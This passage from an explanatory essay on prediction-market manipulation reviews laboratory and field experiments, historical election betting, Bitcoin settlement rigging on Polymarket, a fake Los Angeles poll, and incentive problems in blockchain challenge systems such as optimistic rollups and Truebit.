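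Traders in all five experiments knew that manipulators were or might be present. Only the experiment with managers varied this knowledge, and announcing the manipulators seems to have helped a little. Knowing which way manipulators will push the price may help more. In Hanson, Oprea and Porter's market, everyone could allow for an upward push, but in the Deck experiment, a trader who saw heavy buying couldn't tell whether it came from honest optimists or from a manipulator hiding the fact that the asset was worthless.

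These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the experiments also differed in their rules and in how observers made their forecasts. No single experiment has varied the manipulator's bonus, knowledge and budget one at a time.

### Nobody had to pay for information

All five experiments compared markets with and without manipulators, and none showed manipulators increasing accuracy. But the researchers were mostly testing whether manipulators would reduce accuracy, and some designs left little room for improvement. In the experiment with managers, prices already identified the true state more than nine times in ten. The markets run by Oprea and colleagues left more room, because prices reflected only part of the traders' information. Only Veiga and Vorsatz described in advance a situation in which their manipulator might make the price more accurate.

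The larger gap is that every experimenter gave traders information for free, and no trader could pay to find out more. Hanson, Oprea and Porter ruled out one possible value for each half of their traders. Oprea and colleagues gave each trader one fallible clue, as did Deck and colleagues. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan informed their traders in groups of four. Veiga and Vorsatz chose at random who would be informed, except in sessions where everyone was informed.

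In Hanson and Oprea's theory, manipulators improve prices mainly by making it worthwhile for traders to become informed. These experiments could not detect that effect. They tested a weaker one, in which people trade more heavily on what they already know, and they limited even that. Traders had small budgets, and in the experiments with the robot and with the managers they could not sell shares they didn't own. The theory predicts less accurate prices when informed traders cannot increase their orders to match the noise.

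The trading losses in the Deck experiment give some indication of what traders would have done if they had needed to buy their clues. The traders got clues for free and still lost 9% when a manipulator was active. Few people would pay for clues that left them with a loss, although a much better clue might have been worth buying.

A proper test would charge traders for clues and check whether more of them buy when an unpredictable manipulator may be present. Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2018) charged for clues in *Information (Non)Aggregation in Markets with Costly Signal Acquisition*, but their markets had no manipulators. They were studying whether a market can pool information that traders have to buy. Traders in working markets, such as those in the field experiment reported in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, decide for themselves how much to find out.

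## A field experiment that pushed prices in 817 prediction markets

Laboratory markets close within minutes, too soon to show whether traders would eventually reverse a manipulator's effect on the price. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, the economists Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi followed live markets for up to two months. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they placed bets on Manifold, a website where users create and settle their own markets. For each of 817 markets, they chose at random, with equal odds, whether to buy "yes" shares until the price rose by 5 percentage points, buy "no" shares until it fell by 5, or do nothing.

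Researchers who study a real attack, such as those on the Bush contract in 2004, have to guess how the price would have moved without it. In this experiment, markets were randomly assigned to be pushed up or down, so a lasting gap between the two groups' average prices must come from the pushes.

Manifold users traded in Mana, a currency that cost $1 per 100 units. They could not turn it back into dollars, but they could donate it to charity at the same rate, and the site ranked them by their earnings. Users respond to these rewards. When Manifold announced in April 2024 that Mana would soon be worth a tenth as much in donations, the number of gifts to the most popular charity fund rose more than a hundredfold within a week. The prices are also decent forecasts. Markets at 40% have settled at "yes" about 40% of the time.

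The questions covered artificial intelligence, American politics, the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, sport and other topics. Most of the markets were small, with an average of 27 traders. Rasooly and Rozzi required at least ten traders and left out any market in which a 5-point push would have cost more than 200 Mana, or $2.

### How long the pushes lasted

The bets opened a gap of 10 points between the two pushed groups. Other traders had undone 25% of the average push after a week, 31% after 30 days and 44% after 60 days, when the gap was 5.6 points. Rasooly and Rozzi had expected prices to revert much more.

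The gap is statistically significant at all three dates (p < 0.01). Its size after 60 days is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 8 points. The researchers had planned to stop at 30 days but added the 60-day reading after seeing how strong the effect still was. By then 46 of the markets had settled, which removes any effect of a push on the price. In the other 771 the gap was 5.9 points.

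A push in a random direction carries no information, so any part of it that remains in the price adds to the market's error, though only slightly for pushes this small. If a price is typically 20 points from the true probability, a remaining push of 3.7 points raises the typical error to √(20² + 3.7²), or about 20.3 points.

### Which markets corrected more

Rasooly and Rozzi announced in advance which market features they would examine. One was whether the same question was also on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site that Manifold users often discuss. A trader who can look up a second estimate has less need to rely on the market price as evidence.

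| Feature of the market | Reversion in a week with the feature | Reversion in a week without it | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% | 0.096 |
| Somebody had traded in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.041 |
| More traders than usual | 33% | 17% | 0.056 |
| More comments than usual | 31% | 16% | 0.071 |
| More total trading than usual | 31% | 19% | 0.191 |

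Only one of these differences is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, and with five tests there was a fair chance that one would pass by luck. The Metaculus comparison uses about 76 markets, roughly 25 per treatment. The experiment also didn't randomize these features, and questions that appear on two sites may simply be better known or more clearly worded.

Still, all five differences point in the same direction, and finer comparisons show the same pattern. Reversion reached 37% in the quarter of markets with the most traders and 46% in the quarter with the most trading. In both groups, more than half of the price change remained a week later.

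Some of the low reversion may be due to inattention, since a wrong price can last a long time if no one is looking at it. In most of the 817 markets, nobody had traded in the day before the push.

### The same experiment with dollars

In September 2024 Manifold announced a second currency, Sweepcash, which users could exchange for dollars at about one to one. This let Rasooly and Rozzi check whether their result depended on charity money. Between December 2024 and February 2025 they pushed prices in 110 Sweepcash markets, up in some and down in the others. They pushed by 4 points instead of 5 because their first findings were already circulating and they worried that repeated 5-point bets would look suspicious.

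The initial gap of 8 points fell to 5.9 after one day and 4.6 after six, a reversion of 42%. Manifold then abolished Sweepcash, so the researchers got a seventh daily reading from only 89 of the markets.

Correction looks faster here than in the first experiment, but the sample is small (the confidence interval after six days runs from about 2 to 7.5 points) and the Sweepcash markets were busier. Among markets with a trade in the previous 24 hours, reversion was 43% with dollars and 51% with Mana, so real money made no visible difference. The pushes were cheap, costing $15.72 on average and $175 at most.

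### Why traders stop short of full correction

Traders on Manifold deal with an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and sets the price from its own stock of shares. If it holds y "yes" shares and n "no" shares, then

price of "yes" = n / (n + y)

When someone spends x units on "yes", the program adds x "yes" shares and x "no" shares to its stock. It then gives the buyer "yes" shares until the product of its two share counts returns to its old value. Suppose the program starts with 1,000 of each, so the price is 50%. A buyer who spends 106 units receives 201 "yes" shares. The program is left with about 905 "yes" shares and 1,106 "no" shares, which puts the price at 55%.

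Rasooly and Rozzi simulated this market with 11 traders who had 100 units each. Their beliefs ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and they were cautious in the same way as the traders in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model. Randomly chosen traders adjusted their holdings one at a time. After the price settled at 50%, an outsider pushed it to 55% and kept his shares.

Optimists respond to the higher price by selling some of their "yes" shares, and pessimists buy more "no" shares, which lowers the price. In the simulation, the price stops falling at about 53%, short of its original 50%, with only 40% of the push undone. The traders' beliefs are fixed at this point, so none of them has mistaken the push for news.

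The traders stop before the price returns to 50% because at that price each of them already held exactly as much as she wanted. To bring it all the way back, they would have to take the other side of the outsider's 201 shares, which would add risk but no extra profit at 50%. The remaining three-point gap compensates cautious traders for carrying that risk.

A rough calculation gives the same answer. Near 50%, the program moves the price by one point for every 40 shares that people buy on balance. For each point that the price stays above 50%, the 11 traders together want to hold about 26 fewer "yes" shares, counting a "no" share as minus one. (Traders with extreme beliefs adjust little, because they have already staked most of their money.) If the price comes to rest d points above 50%, then

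201 − 26d = 40d

and d is about 3. With 61 traders there are more people to share the risk, and reversion in the simulation rises to 82%. If the 11 traders all start out believing 50%, it is 52%.

Learning from the price makes correction weaker still. Rasooly and Rozzi let each trader move a fraction a of the way from her own belief to the current price:

new belief = a × price + (1 − a) × old belief

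Reversion falls from 40% to 37% when a is 0.2, to 26% when a is 0.6, and to 16% when a is 0.8. When a is 1, every trader believes the current price, whatever it is, so nobody sees anything to correct and the push is permanent.

The field results can't distinguish between these explanations. A reversion of 44% after two months is equally consistent with a market in which nobody was fooled but traders had little money to spare, a richer market in which many traders took the push as news, or one in which hardly anybody was paying attention. The Metaculus comparison is the best evidence that learning mattered, but it is weak evidence.

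The model also gives an estimate of what correctors stood to gain. In the example, the outsider pays 106 units for shares that are worth about 101 if the true chance is 50%. His expected loss of 5 units is the most that others can expect to gain by reversing the push. In a Manifold market at 50%, where a push cost at most 200 Mana, the same arithmetic gives a gain of about 10 Mana, worth ten cents as a charity donation. The average Sweepcash push would have offered about 60 cents, and few people will research a question for either amount.

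As in the dam market, correcting a bigger error pays disproportionately more. In the example, a push of 10 points instead of 5 would raise the prize from 5 units to about 21. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that very large pushes would also fade because other traders would not find the new price believable. They think their own pushes may have lasted because a 5-point change left the price looking plausible.

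### Earlier pushes that disappeared

Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, placed bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks and then cancelled them. A racetrack pools the money bet on a race and divides it among those who backed the winner, so a large bet visibly changes a horse's odds. He compared each horse he bet on with another at similar odds. His bets drew slightly more money to the horse, but the net effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. According to Rasooly and Rozzi, he cancelled after about 12 minutes, and the effect had disappeared within about 20.

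Camerer ran a different test from the Manifold experiment, which explains the apparent contradiction between their results. When he cancelled a bet, his own money left the pool, so the odds could stay distorted only if other bettors had followed him. On Manifold the bet stayed in the market, and other traders had to risk their own money to offset it. Camerer therefore measured only whether bettors learned from his bets, and found that on balance they learned very little. In a working paper, Camerer (1996) concluded that bettors did not mistake his bets for information. The published version, also titled *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, concluded that some did and some didn't, and that their actions roughly cancelled out.

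Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, report an experiment closer to the one on Manifold. In 2000, one of them made 11 planned trades in the presidential contracts on the Iowa Electronic Markets, totaling $3,116, or about 2% of all trading in those contracts. He used a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which candidate to back, and traded late in the evening, when few people were watching, so that the price changes had a good chance of lasting. The trades moved prices by about 4% on average within half an hour. Half of that change had reversed within two hours, and all of it within twelve.

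The Iowa market had two linked contracts, one on who would win the popular vote and one on each candidate's share of it. Some of the trades were in only one of them, and the price of the other barely moved. It should have moved too if other traders had mistaken these trades for news about the campaign.

About a thousand people were active in the Iowa contracts, compared with 27 in the average Manifold market, and they could check any price against the linked contract and the polls. The model predicts more reversion under those conditions. A test of eleven trades in a single election could also miss a small lasting effect. Still, the difference between a few hours and two months is very large and is a good reason not to apply the Manifold figures to a busy national election market.

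Rhode and Strumpf also studied New York's election betting between 1880 and 1944. In 1916, people wagered $158 million there (in 2000 dollars), more than twice what the campaigns spent. Party operatives bet openly, and newspapers often accused them of trying to improve their candidate's odds. Rhode and Strumpf found 46 such accusations. In 27 of them, the only charge was that people had made fake bets with friends or bluffed by offering a bet and withdrawing it when someone accepted. These tactics had little or no effect on the odds.

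The other 19 cases involved real money. When newspapers accused Democrats of manipulating a presidential race, the Democrat's price jumped by about 12 points within about a day and returned to its old range a few days later. When Rhode and Strumpf added races for governor and mayor, where people bet much less, the price was still above its earlier range after five days. They suggest that manipulation lasted longer in local races. This is weak evidence, because the newspapers may have been wrong and real news may have moved some of the odds, but it fits the pattern on Manifold.

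Their third case is the pair of attacks on the Bush contract in 2004. Trade-by-trade records show that the effect of the September attack took about 45 minutes to fade, while the effect of the October attack was no longer statistically detectable three minutes after it ended. The October trader put up around $20,000 and would have lost more than a tenth of it by buying back immediately. But Rhode and Strumpf point out that the attack worked if its aim was publicity. The price drop was covered in several papers, including *The Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000.

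### What the Manifold experiment could not test

Hanson and Oprea's theory concerns traders who expect manipulators and prepare for them. Nobody on Manifold expected these pushes, whether in the markets that Rasooly and Rozzi pushed or in the ones they left alone. The experiment therefore measures how long a small, hidden, one-off push lasts, not whether traders would do more research if they knew that large, uninformed bets might arrive at any time. Even a trader who suspected a push could have gained only about ten cents from it.

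Rasooly and Rozzi recorded prices but did not report whether the pushed markets were more or less accurate than the untouched ones. Testing the effect on accuracy directly would need a different design. An experimenter could announce in a random half of the markets that an uninformed account will bet there from time to time, then compare the accuracy of the two halves at settlement.

The researchers think their results understate the danger because they made a single bet in each market and never defended it, whereas a real manipulator could bet repeatedly, vary the amounts and talk up the price in the comments. That is true, but each extra bet would also increase the reward for traders who correct the price and give them another clue that something was wrong.

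More surprisingly, they expect a push of a given number of points to last longer in rich markets, because it costs more to undo and because traders may see an expensive bet as a stronger sign of inside knowledge. Nobody has tested this at scale, since doing so would be expensive and very rich markets are rare.

### Thin election markets in 2026

PBS News' *2026's elections could test how skyrocketing trading on prediction markets affects races* (2026) describes officials' fears that so much betting will damage confidence in elections. But heavy trading across a platform does not protect a market with little trading from manipulation.

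Matt Mahan, the mayor of San Jose, entered the race for governor of California in early 2026. A single Polymarket account spent more than $44,000 on contracts that he would win and drove the price up to 96%, while polls gave him about 4% of the vote. The Thai business newspaper bangkokbiznews (2026) described the trade, drawing partly on Bloomberg's reporting. Other traders bet against Mahan and the price came down, but by then the *New York Post* and others had reported a surge of support for him.

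At another point in the same race, San José Spotlight, a local news site, reported that Mahan was trading at 13% in a $4 million market on Kalshi, while every poll it cited had him below 5%. Polls measure support rather than the chance of winning, so 13% was not necessarily wrong. If it was about right, anyone who sold a Mahan contract at 96 cents could expect to make 83 cents on it. An error that large and obvious gives traders a strong financial incentive to correct it.

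Traders earn much less from smaller distortions in thin markets. bangkokbiznews describes a CNN segment in which the analyst Harry Enten cited a Kalshi market on the next Speaker of the House. Only $16,000 had been traded in that market. Judging by the standing offers in a market of similar size, a few hundred dollars could move the odds by 10 points.

Suppose a manipulator spends $300 to push such a price from 50 cents to 60, buying at an average of 55. If the contracts are worth 50 cents, the manipulator overpays by 5 cents on each of about 545 contracts, so the traders who correct the price can expect to earn about $27 in total. That gives them little incentive to research congressional politics, even though a national television audience may see the price. *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (Allyn, 2026) suggests that a manipulator may not even have to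 trade. It reports on a stunt with fake polls, though the person behind the stunt may not have been trying to rig the markets.

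## Bets whose outcome or evidence can be rigged

On Manifold, manipulators changed a contract's price but not its payout, so anyone who bet against them could profit at settlement. That profit disappears if manipulators can also change what the bet settles on.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an asset's price is above a certain level at noon. A manipulator buys 10,000 contracts at 50 cents each, for $5,000. If the price finishes above that level, he receives $10,000, a gain of $5,000, so he profits from any sure way of raising the price enough for less than $5,000. He can do better by waiting until a few seconds before noon and intervening only if the price is just below the level. His contracts are then about to become worthless, so he would spend up to $10,000 to save them.

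A corrector who has studied the asset puts the chance at 40% and sells at 50 cents, expecting to make 10 cents a contract. If the manipulator then lifts the asset's price over the line, she loses 50 cents a contract, although her estimate was right. Each contract she sells him also adds to his reward for rigging the result, whereas it would add to his expected loss if he could only push the contract's price. A market with many well-funded correctors is hard to push, but it also lets him buy a large position at a fair price.

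When a bettor can rig the outcome, a trader who guesses his plan can make money only by buying alongside him, so the price becomes a forecast of the rigging.

### Ten seconds of Bitcoin trading

In February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin is at or above its starting price five minutes later. A new one opens every five minutes. Until August, each contract settled on a single reading of a price that the data service Chainlink compiles from many exchanges. Bitcoin moves by less than 0.07% in half of these windows, so a small push to the price at the end can change the result.

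*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, by David Dai, Ruizhe Jia and Shihao Yu, compares the contract's first eight weeks with trading on Binance, the largest Bitcoin exchange. Polymarket's blockchain is public, so the researchers could track the profits of all the roughly 243,000 wallets that traded the contract.

A burst of trading just before settlement could be a reaction to news, so they looked for two further signs of manipulation. The first was a price change that faded after the contract settled, since news should have a lasting effect on Bitcoin's price. The second was that the bursts came when moving the price could change the bet's result, since nobody has a reason to pay to move it otherwise.

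After Polymarket began offering such contracts, net buying or selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50% relative to the rest of the window. About a tenth of the price change in those ten seconds reversed in the next ten. In the 6% of windows where the contract was priced between 40 and 60 cents just before the close, about a quarter reversed, and the final burst of buying or selling was nearly four times as large as in other windows.

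The researchers then selected the 10% of windows with the largest final bursts, each at least 16 times the window's typical ten-second flow. The table shows how often the less likely side won when such a burst backed it, and how often it won in all other windows. The last two columns cover August to October 2026, after Polymarket changed the settlement rule.

| Price of the likelier side shortly before the close | Underdog's wins in other windows | Underdog's wins with a large burst behind it | Other windows, new rule | Large burst, new rule |
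|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 60 cents | 41% | 65% | 46% | 24% |
| 60 to 70 cents | 29% | 68% | 33% | 16% |
| 70 to 80 cents | 18% | 54% | 24% | 23% |
| 80 to 90 cents | 9% | 54% | 13% | 12% |
| 90 cents to $1 | 1% | 34% | 2% | 2.5% |

Under the old rule, when a large burst went against a side that traders had priced at 90 cents or more, that side lost about a third of the time. This also counts against the most obvious innocent explanation, that market makers who had sold contracts were buying Bitcoin to hedge. The price of a 95-cent contract barely responds to small changes in Bitcoin's price, so they would have had almost no risk to hedge.

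Ordinary bettors lost the most. In the 1,613 windows with the largest bursts, 821 wallets gained $8.2 million, while market makers lost $0.6 million and everyone else lost $7.6 million. These sums are less reliable than the win rates. The researchers labelled the 821 wallets manipulators because each traded in at least five of these windows and made at least $2,000 in them, but they accept that a trader could do that by luck. The wallets roughly broke even in the other windows, as lucky traders would too.

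Bettors can lose even if they never trade with a manipulator. In the researchers' model, market makers on the Bitcoin exchange know that a late buyer may only be trying to rig a contract, so they raise the price less in response. If Bitcoin falls early, someone who has bet on "up" needs late purchases to lift the price back above the contract's threshold. In a numerical example, she still pays 50 cents for the contract, but her chance of winning falls from 50% to 47%.

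Bitcoin's price also responds less to genuine news, so it becomes less informative. In Hanson and Oprea's theory, manipulators' orders make the price more informative, partly because its assumptions differ. In Kyle's market, an informed trader doubles her order when the noise doubles. In the Bitcoin model, every order is for one unit, nobody decides whether to do research, and the manipulator takes a turn that an informed trader might have had. In Kumar and Seppi's (1992) earlier model of the same scheme, prices stay equally informative. The direct evidence that manipulation harmed Bitcoin's price is the reversal, which was over within about ten seconds.

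Correctors can make only a small profit from that reversal. If a manipulator pushes Bitcoin's price up by 0.08% and a quarter of that rise reverses, someone who sells $1 million of Bitcoin at the peak makes $200 before fees. The manipulator may have thousands of dollars at stake in the bet.

Dai, Jia and Yu propose longer-running contracts. Given more time, Bitcoin usually ends further from its starting price, so a push changes the outcome less often. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract settled in the same way, but the final burst rose by only 7% and there was no reversal. The extra time alone probably doesn't explain so large a difference, because if Bitcoin moves at random, its typical distance from the start is only √3 (about 1.7) times as great after fifteen minutes as after five. The fifteen-minute figures also come from an earlier period, when fewer people may have known the trick.

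Polymarket announced another remedy on 30 July, a month after the researchers posted their first version. Since 14 August 2026, the five-minute contract has settled on Bitcoin's average price over 60 seconds, which a push in the last ten seconds moves only a sixth as far. After the change, large bursts no longer helped the underdog (see table). They also stopped clustering in close contests, which is the best evidence that somebody had been aiming them. Both remedies make the result harder to rig, but neither pays anyone to correct a rigged result.

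### When the traders decide the outcome

The Bitcoin manipulators had to spend money to get their result, but an employee who bets on whether her team will meet a deadline can influence the outcome by working faster or slower. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models a company market of this kind. Optimists bet on success and work to help the project, while pessimists bet on failure and work to obstruct it. Much of this effort cancels out.

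When traders can help or hinder the project they are betting on, its chances change if one side works harder than the other. In the model, a given effort multiplies the odds of success by a fixed amount, so a trader expects it to change the probability most if he thinks success is about as likely as failure. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 raises a chance of 50% to 60%, but a chance of 10% to only about 14%. If two traders are equally cautious and the price is below 50 cents, the optimist's belief is nearer to 50%, so he works harder than the pessimist and the project becomes more likely to succeed. Above 50 cents, the pessimist works harder and it becomes less likely to succeed. The price remains a sound forecast, but the betting has moved the project's chances towards 50% and made the outcome harder to predict.

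Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, asked when traders in this position would collude instead of forecasting. Their model has two people, Alice and Bob, each with a private clue. Alice trades first, and Bob may trade after her. Each then votes 0 or 1, and the contract pays the average of the two votes in dollars. If Bob has not traded, he votes in line with his clue.

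The price starts at 50 cents, and an automated market maker rewards people for moving it towards the final result. Under one widely used rule, a trader who moves the price from p to r gains

v ln(r/p) + (1 − v) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))

where v is the average vote. If Alice raises the price to p, she will vote 1, because she now profits from a high result. Bob has two choices. He can vote 1 as well and move the price to $1, which earns him ln(1/p). Or he can vote 0, which makes the result 50 cents, and move the price back there, which earns him

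½ ln(0.5/p) + ½ ln(0.5/(1 − p))

Bob earns more by joining Alice as long as p is below 0.8. Alice therefore stops at 80 cents, which leaves Bob just enough profit to make collusion worthwhile. Together they take the maximum the market maker can lose. Chakraborty and Das calculate in *Trading On A Rigged Game* that Alice gets about 68% of it and Bob 32%. Bob's clue has no effect on the result.

Collusion is profitable when the people who decide the outcome are likely enough to bet on it. If Bob will almost certainly stay out and vote honestly, Alice does better to predict his vote, and her price is then informative. But even a small chance that Bob bets can be enough to make her collude. In an example with a slightly different reward rule, Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob's clue is 1, and she colludes if he is at least about 5% likely to bet.

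The model deliberately assumes a worst case, in which two people control everything, and it has little bearing on a national election with millions of voters. It fits small groups better, including exchanges such as Augur, where the people whose votes settle a contract can also bet on it. The natural safeguard is to keep such people out of the market. Allyn reports that Kalshi bars political staff from betting on their own races, and that the platforms caught former congressman George Santos betting that he would not attend the State of the Union address.

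### The fake Los Angeles poll

A manipulator who can't change how a bet is settled may still be able to fake the evidence that traders rely on. In August 2026 an unknown company, Median Strategies, published three made-up election polls. One showed the mayor of Los Angeles, Karen Bass, about 12 points ahead of her challenger, and Bass shared it on social media.

*What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) reported that Kalshi's price for a Bass victory rose from about 63 cents to 65 within fifteen minutes. On Polymarket, around twenty accounts bought thousands of contracts on her within minutes, although a typical trade that week had been under $10. The fake polls for Wisconsin and Nevada had no visible effect on prices.

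Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*, followed the Los Angeles prices for longer. Kalshi's price peaked at 67.2 cents, and Polymarket's rose from 61 cents the day before the poll to 70 cents on 17 August. Some of that rise may have had other causes.

The fake lasted about four days. On 17 August, after Noah Goldberg of the *Los Angeles Times* pursued the story, the company admitted to the paper that the numbers were not real. *The New York Times* and the polling site FiftyPlusOne had already left the polls out of their databases because the company wouldn't answer basic questions. Goldberg gained a story and the two databases' publishers protected their reputations, but none of the three news reports mentions a trader who profited by exposing the fake.

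A trader would have earned little by doing so. Selling 1,000 contracts at Kalshi's peak, publishing what she knew and buying them back at 64 cents would have made her about $32, assuming such a thin market could absorb her orders. Kalshi's spokesman told Allyn that election markets are "a filter for misinformation" and that prices had barely reacted. If prices did barely react, nobody had much reason to investigate.

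The poll may not have been an attempt to rig markets. The 21-year-old behind it called it a social experiment and said he had placed no bets on the races. Kalshi found no such bets from his account, and he doesn't appear to have an account on Polymarket, though its overseas site allows anonymous trading. Dayen suspects it was a demonstration of a pump-and-dump, in which someone buys, spreads false news and sells to the people who believe it, but he concedes it is hard to find a large purchase of Bass contracts followed by a sale.

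Fake evidence could do more damage where traders have little other information. In the Wisconsin primary for governor, polls showed David Crowley far behind and Kalshi's traders treated him as a long shot, but he won. A strategist who worked for Crowley complained to Allyn that the markets just react late to polls and news. One upset proves little, since long shots sometimes win. But if the strategist is right, inventing a poll would mislead the markets more effectively than buying contracts.

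### Price, evidence and settlement

The builder in the dam example could attack at any of these points. Suppose again that the true chance of an on-time opening is 40% and a corrector sells contracts at 55 cents.

| Point of attack | What the builder does | Corrector's average result per contract | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Buys contracts until the price reaches 55 cents | Gains 15 cents | Mostly the builder |
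| Evidence | Publishes a forged inspection report, and other traders bid the price up | Gains 15 cents, if she knows the report is false | The traders who believed it |
| Settlement | Stages an opening that the exchange will accept, raising the chance of a payout to 60% | Loses 5 cents | The corrector |

When someone pushes the price away from the true chance, anyone who already knows that chance can profit, and the builder pays most of that profit. By Kalshi's own account, a trader who bet more than $1 million on one candidate in the Los Angeles primary moved the odds for only nine seconds.

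A forged report leaves a corrector the same profit per contract, but fewer people can earn it. Anyone who relies on inspection reports will be fooled, so a corrector has to visit the site or question the inspector. The builder doesn't need to buy contracts to forge a report, so he may lose nothing in the market when she succeeds, and he can forge another report next month. If he bought contracts before publishing the report and sold them before she spoke up, he made a profit.

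If the builder rigs the settlement, traders can't profit from being right about the dam. The more accurate the correctors keep the price, the more attractive rigging becomes, because the builder can buy his contracts at 40 cents instead of 55 before he stages the opening.

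## Claims backed by deposits that anyone may challenge

A builder who forges an inspection report risks nothing if someone exposes it, and whoever exposes it earns little. A deposit can change both. The builder must put up money behind the report, and anyone who proves the report false wins part of that money.

Blockchains use this arrangement to accept computations without repeating them. A blockchain is a public ledger that thousands of computers keep in agreement, mostly by each redoing every calculation, so long calculations are very expensive. An optimistic rollup moves the work to one operator and records the result, which stands unless somebody challenges it. Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, sets out the usual steps:

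1. A user pays the operator a fee to process some transactions.
2. The operator puts up a deposit, does the computation and posts the result.
3. For about seven days, anyone may redo the computation and dispute the result by putting up a deposit of their own.
4. If the challenger is right, the operator loses the deposit. The challenger gets half and the system destroys the rest. If the challenger is wrong, she loses her own deposit.
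5. If nobody objects, the operator takes back the deposit and keeps the fee.

The system destroys half of the deposit because the operator might also be the challenger. An operator who expects to be caught cheating can file the challenge from a second account and recover whatever the system pays out.

*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes how Truebit, a system built on the Ethereum blockchain, settles a dispute without repeating the whole computation there. The operator publishes a fingerprint of the computation's state at c evenly spaced points, and the challenger names the first one that differs from her own. They repeat this for the stretch just before that point until they disagree about a single step, which takes log t / log c rounds for a computation of t steps. With 100 points a round, a trillion steps take six rounds. Ethereum's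 computers then run the disputed step to determine who was right. Neither party can influence the ruling without corrupting Ethereum itself, and one honest challenger is enough to stop a fraud.

### When checking pays

Suppose it costs c to check a claim, and catching a fraud pays B. If a share π of claims is fraudulent, a check earns πB − c on average, so checking loses money if π is below c/B. With c = $1 and B = $100, checkers stop when fewer than 1% of claims are fraudulent.

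The cheat makes a similar calculation. Say the deposit D is $200, half of which goes to the challenger, and the cheat steals G = $1,800 if nobody notices the fraud. If somebody checks a share α of claims, cheating earns (1 − α)G − αD on average. That is positive when α is below G / (G + D), which is 90% here.

Economists call this an inspection game. If checkers looked at every claim, nobody would cheat and every check would waste a dollar, but if they never looked, everybody would cheat. The two sides are in balance only when 1% of claims are fraudulent and checkers look at 90% of all claims, which leaves 0.1% of claims both fraudulent and undetected.

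Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, solved a game of this kind and found that a bigger reward makes people check less. Doubling the deposit to $400 and the reward to $200 halves the fraud rate to 0.5%, but checking falls from 90% to 82%, so undetected fraud only drops from 0.1% to 0.09%. Fining a checker who misses a fraud works better. A $100 fine in the original example would also halve the fraud rate but leave checking at 90%. However, the system can't fine outsiders, only people who have registered and left a deposit.

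Cheats can make this kind of judgment more accurate. Suppose honest operators make mistakes in 0.5% of claims. Without cheats, a $1 check would earn 50 cents on average, so nobody would check and all the mistakes would stand. Cheats raise the share of wrong claims to 1%, which is enough to make people check, and only 0.1% of claims are then wrong and undetected. As in Hanson's argument about research, the occasional large prize pays for finding the ordinary errors too. The remaining errors are more harmful, though, because about half are thefts of $1,800. Averaged over all claims, these thefts cost users 90 cents a claim, while an honest mistake might cost them almost nothing.

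### Several checkers, one reward

Adding checkers leads to more fraud if they have to share the reward. A cheat cares only whether somebody checks, so the chance that at least one checker does stays at 90% however many there are. Each checker checks less often and expects a smaller share, so it takes more fraud to make checking worthwhile.

| Number of checkers | Chance that each one checks | Fraudulent claims | Undetected frauds, as a share of all claims |
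|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 2 | 68% | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| 5 | 37% | 2.1% | 0.21% |
| 10 | 21% | 2.3% | 0.23% |

Mamageishvili and Felten also calculated the rate of false claims for a large rollup with $1 billion to steal, a $1 million deposit and a cost of $1 per check. Going from one checker to twelve raised the rate from 0.9 per million to 5.3 per million. They recommend using as few checkers as possible, with some spares in case one goes offline.

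Many protocols pay only the first successful challenger. Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, show that if N equally fast checkers compete, checking is worthwhile only if the prize is at least N times the cost of a check, plus the winner's cost of completing the dispute. With 50 checkers and a $1 check, that is more than $50, even when everyone knows the claim is false. If whoever orders the blockchain's transactions can sell first place to the highest bidder, the checkers spend the prize on their bids, and no prize is large enough to make checking worthwhile. Paying every successful challenger removes the need to be first, although the deposit must still cover all their costs.

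### The verifier's dilemma

A designer would like to eliminate fraud, but without it the checkers would earn nothing and leave, and fraud would become profitable again. Loi Luu and colleagues named this problem the verifier's dilemma in 2015. The problem is milder in markets, because informed traders can profit from careless gamblers even when there is no manipulator.

Arbitrum, one of the two largest optimistic rollups, currently has this problem. *One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that anyone may now dispute Arbitrum's results, but a challenger must lock up at least 3,600 ether (Ethereum's currency) and typically earns nothing as long as every claim is correct.

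Some people check anyway. Landis points out that frequent users want to know that their own transactions are safe, and that traders need the data that checking produces. Their reward comes from outside the challenge system, so they still have a reason to check when there is no fraud. But it is hard to know how many there are. *Looking for Attention* (2025) observes that checkers have little reason to post anything while no fraud occurs, so an attentive checker looks the same as one who has stopped checking.

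### Planted errors

If honest mistakes alone made up more than 1% of claims in the example, checking would be profitable even without fraud. Checkers would then examine every claim, and cheating would never pay. Truebit deliberately creates mistakes to produce this effect.

For each task, the person doing the computation (the solver) commits to two answers, one right and one wrong, before knowing which to present. The choice depends on a random draw that combines the solver's secret number with data from the next block of the blockchain. About once in a thousand tasks, the solver must present the wrong answer. Checkers can't tell a planted error from a real one until after they have decided whether to challenge, and those who challenge a planted error share a jackpot.

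A lone checker who spends $1 on each task needs a $1,000 jackpot to break even. That jackpot gives her reason to check every task even if nobody ever cheats, which in principle resolves the dilemma.

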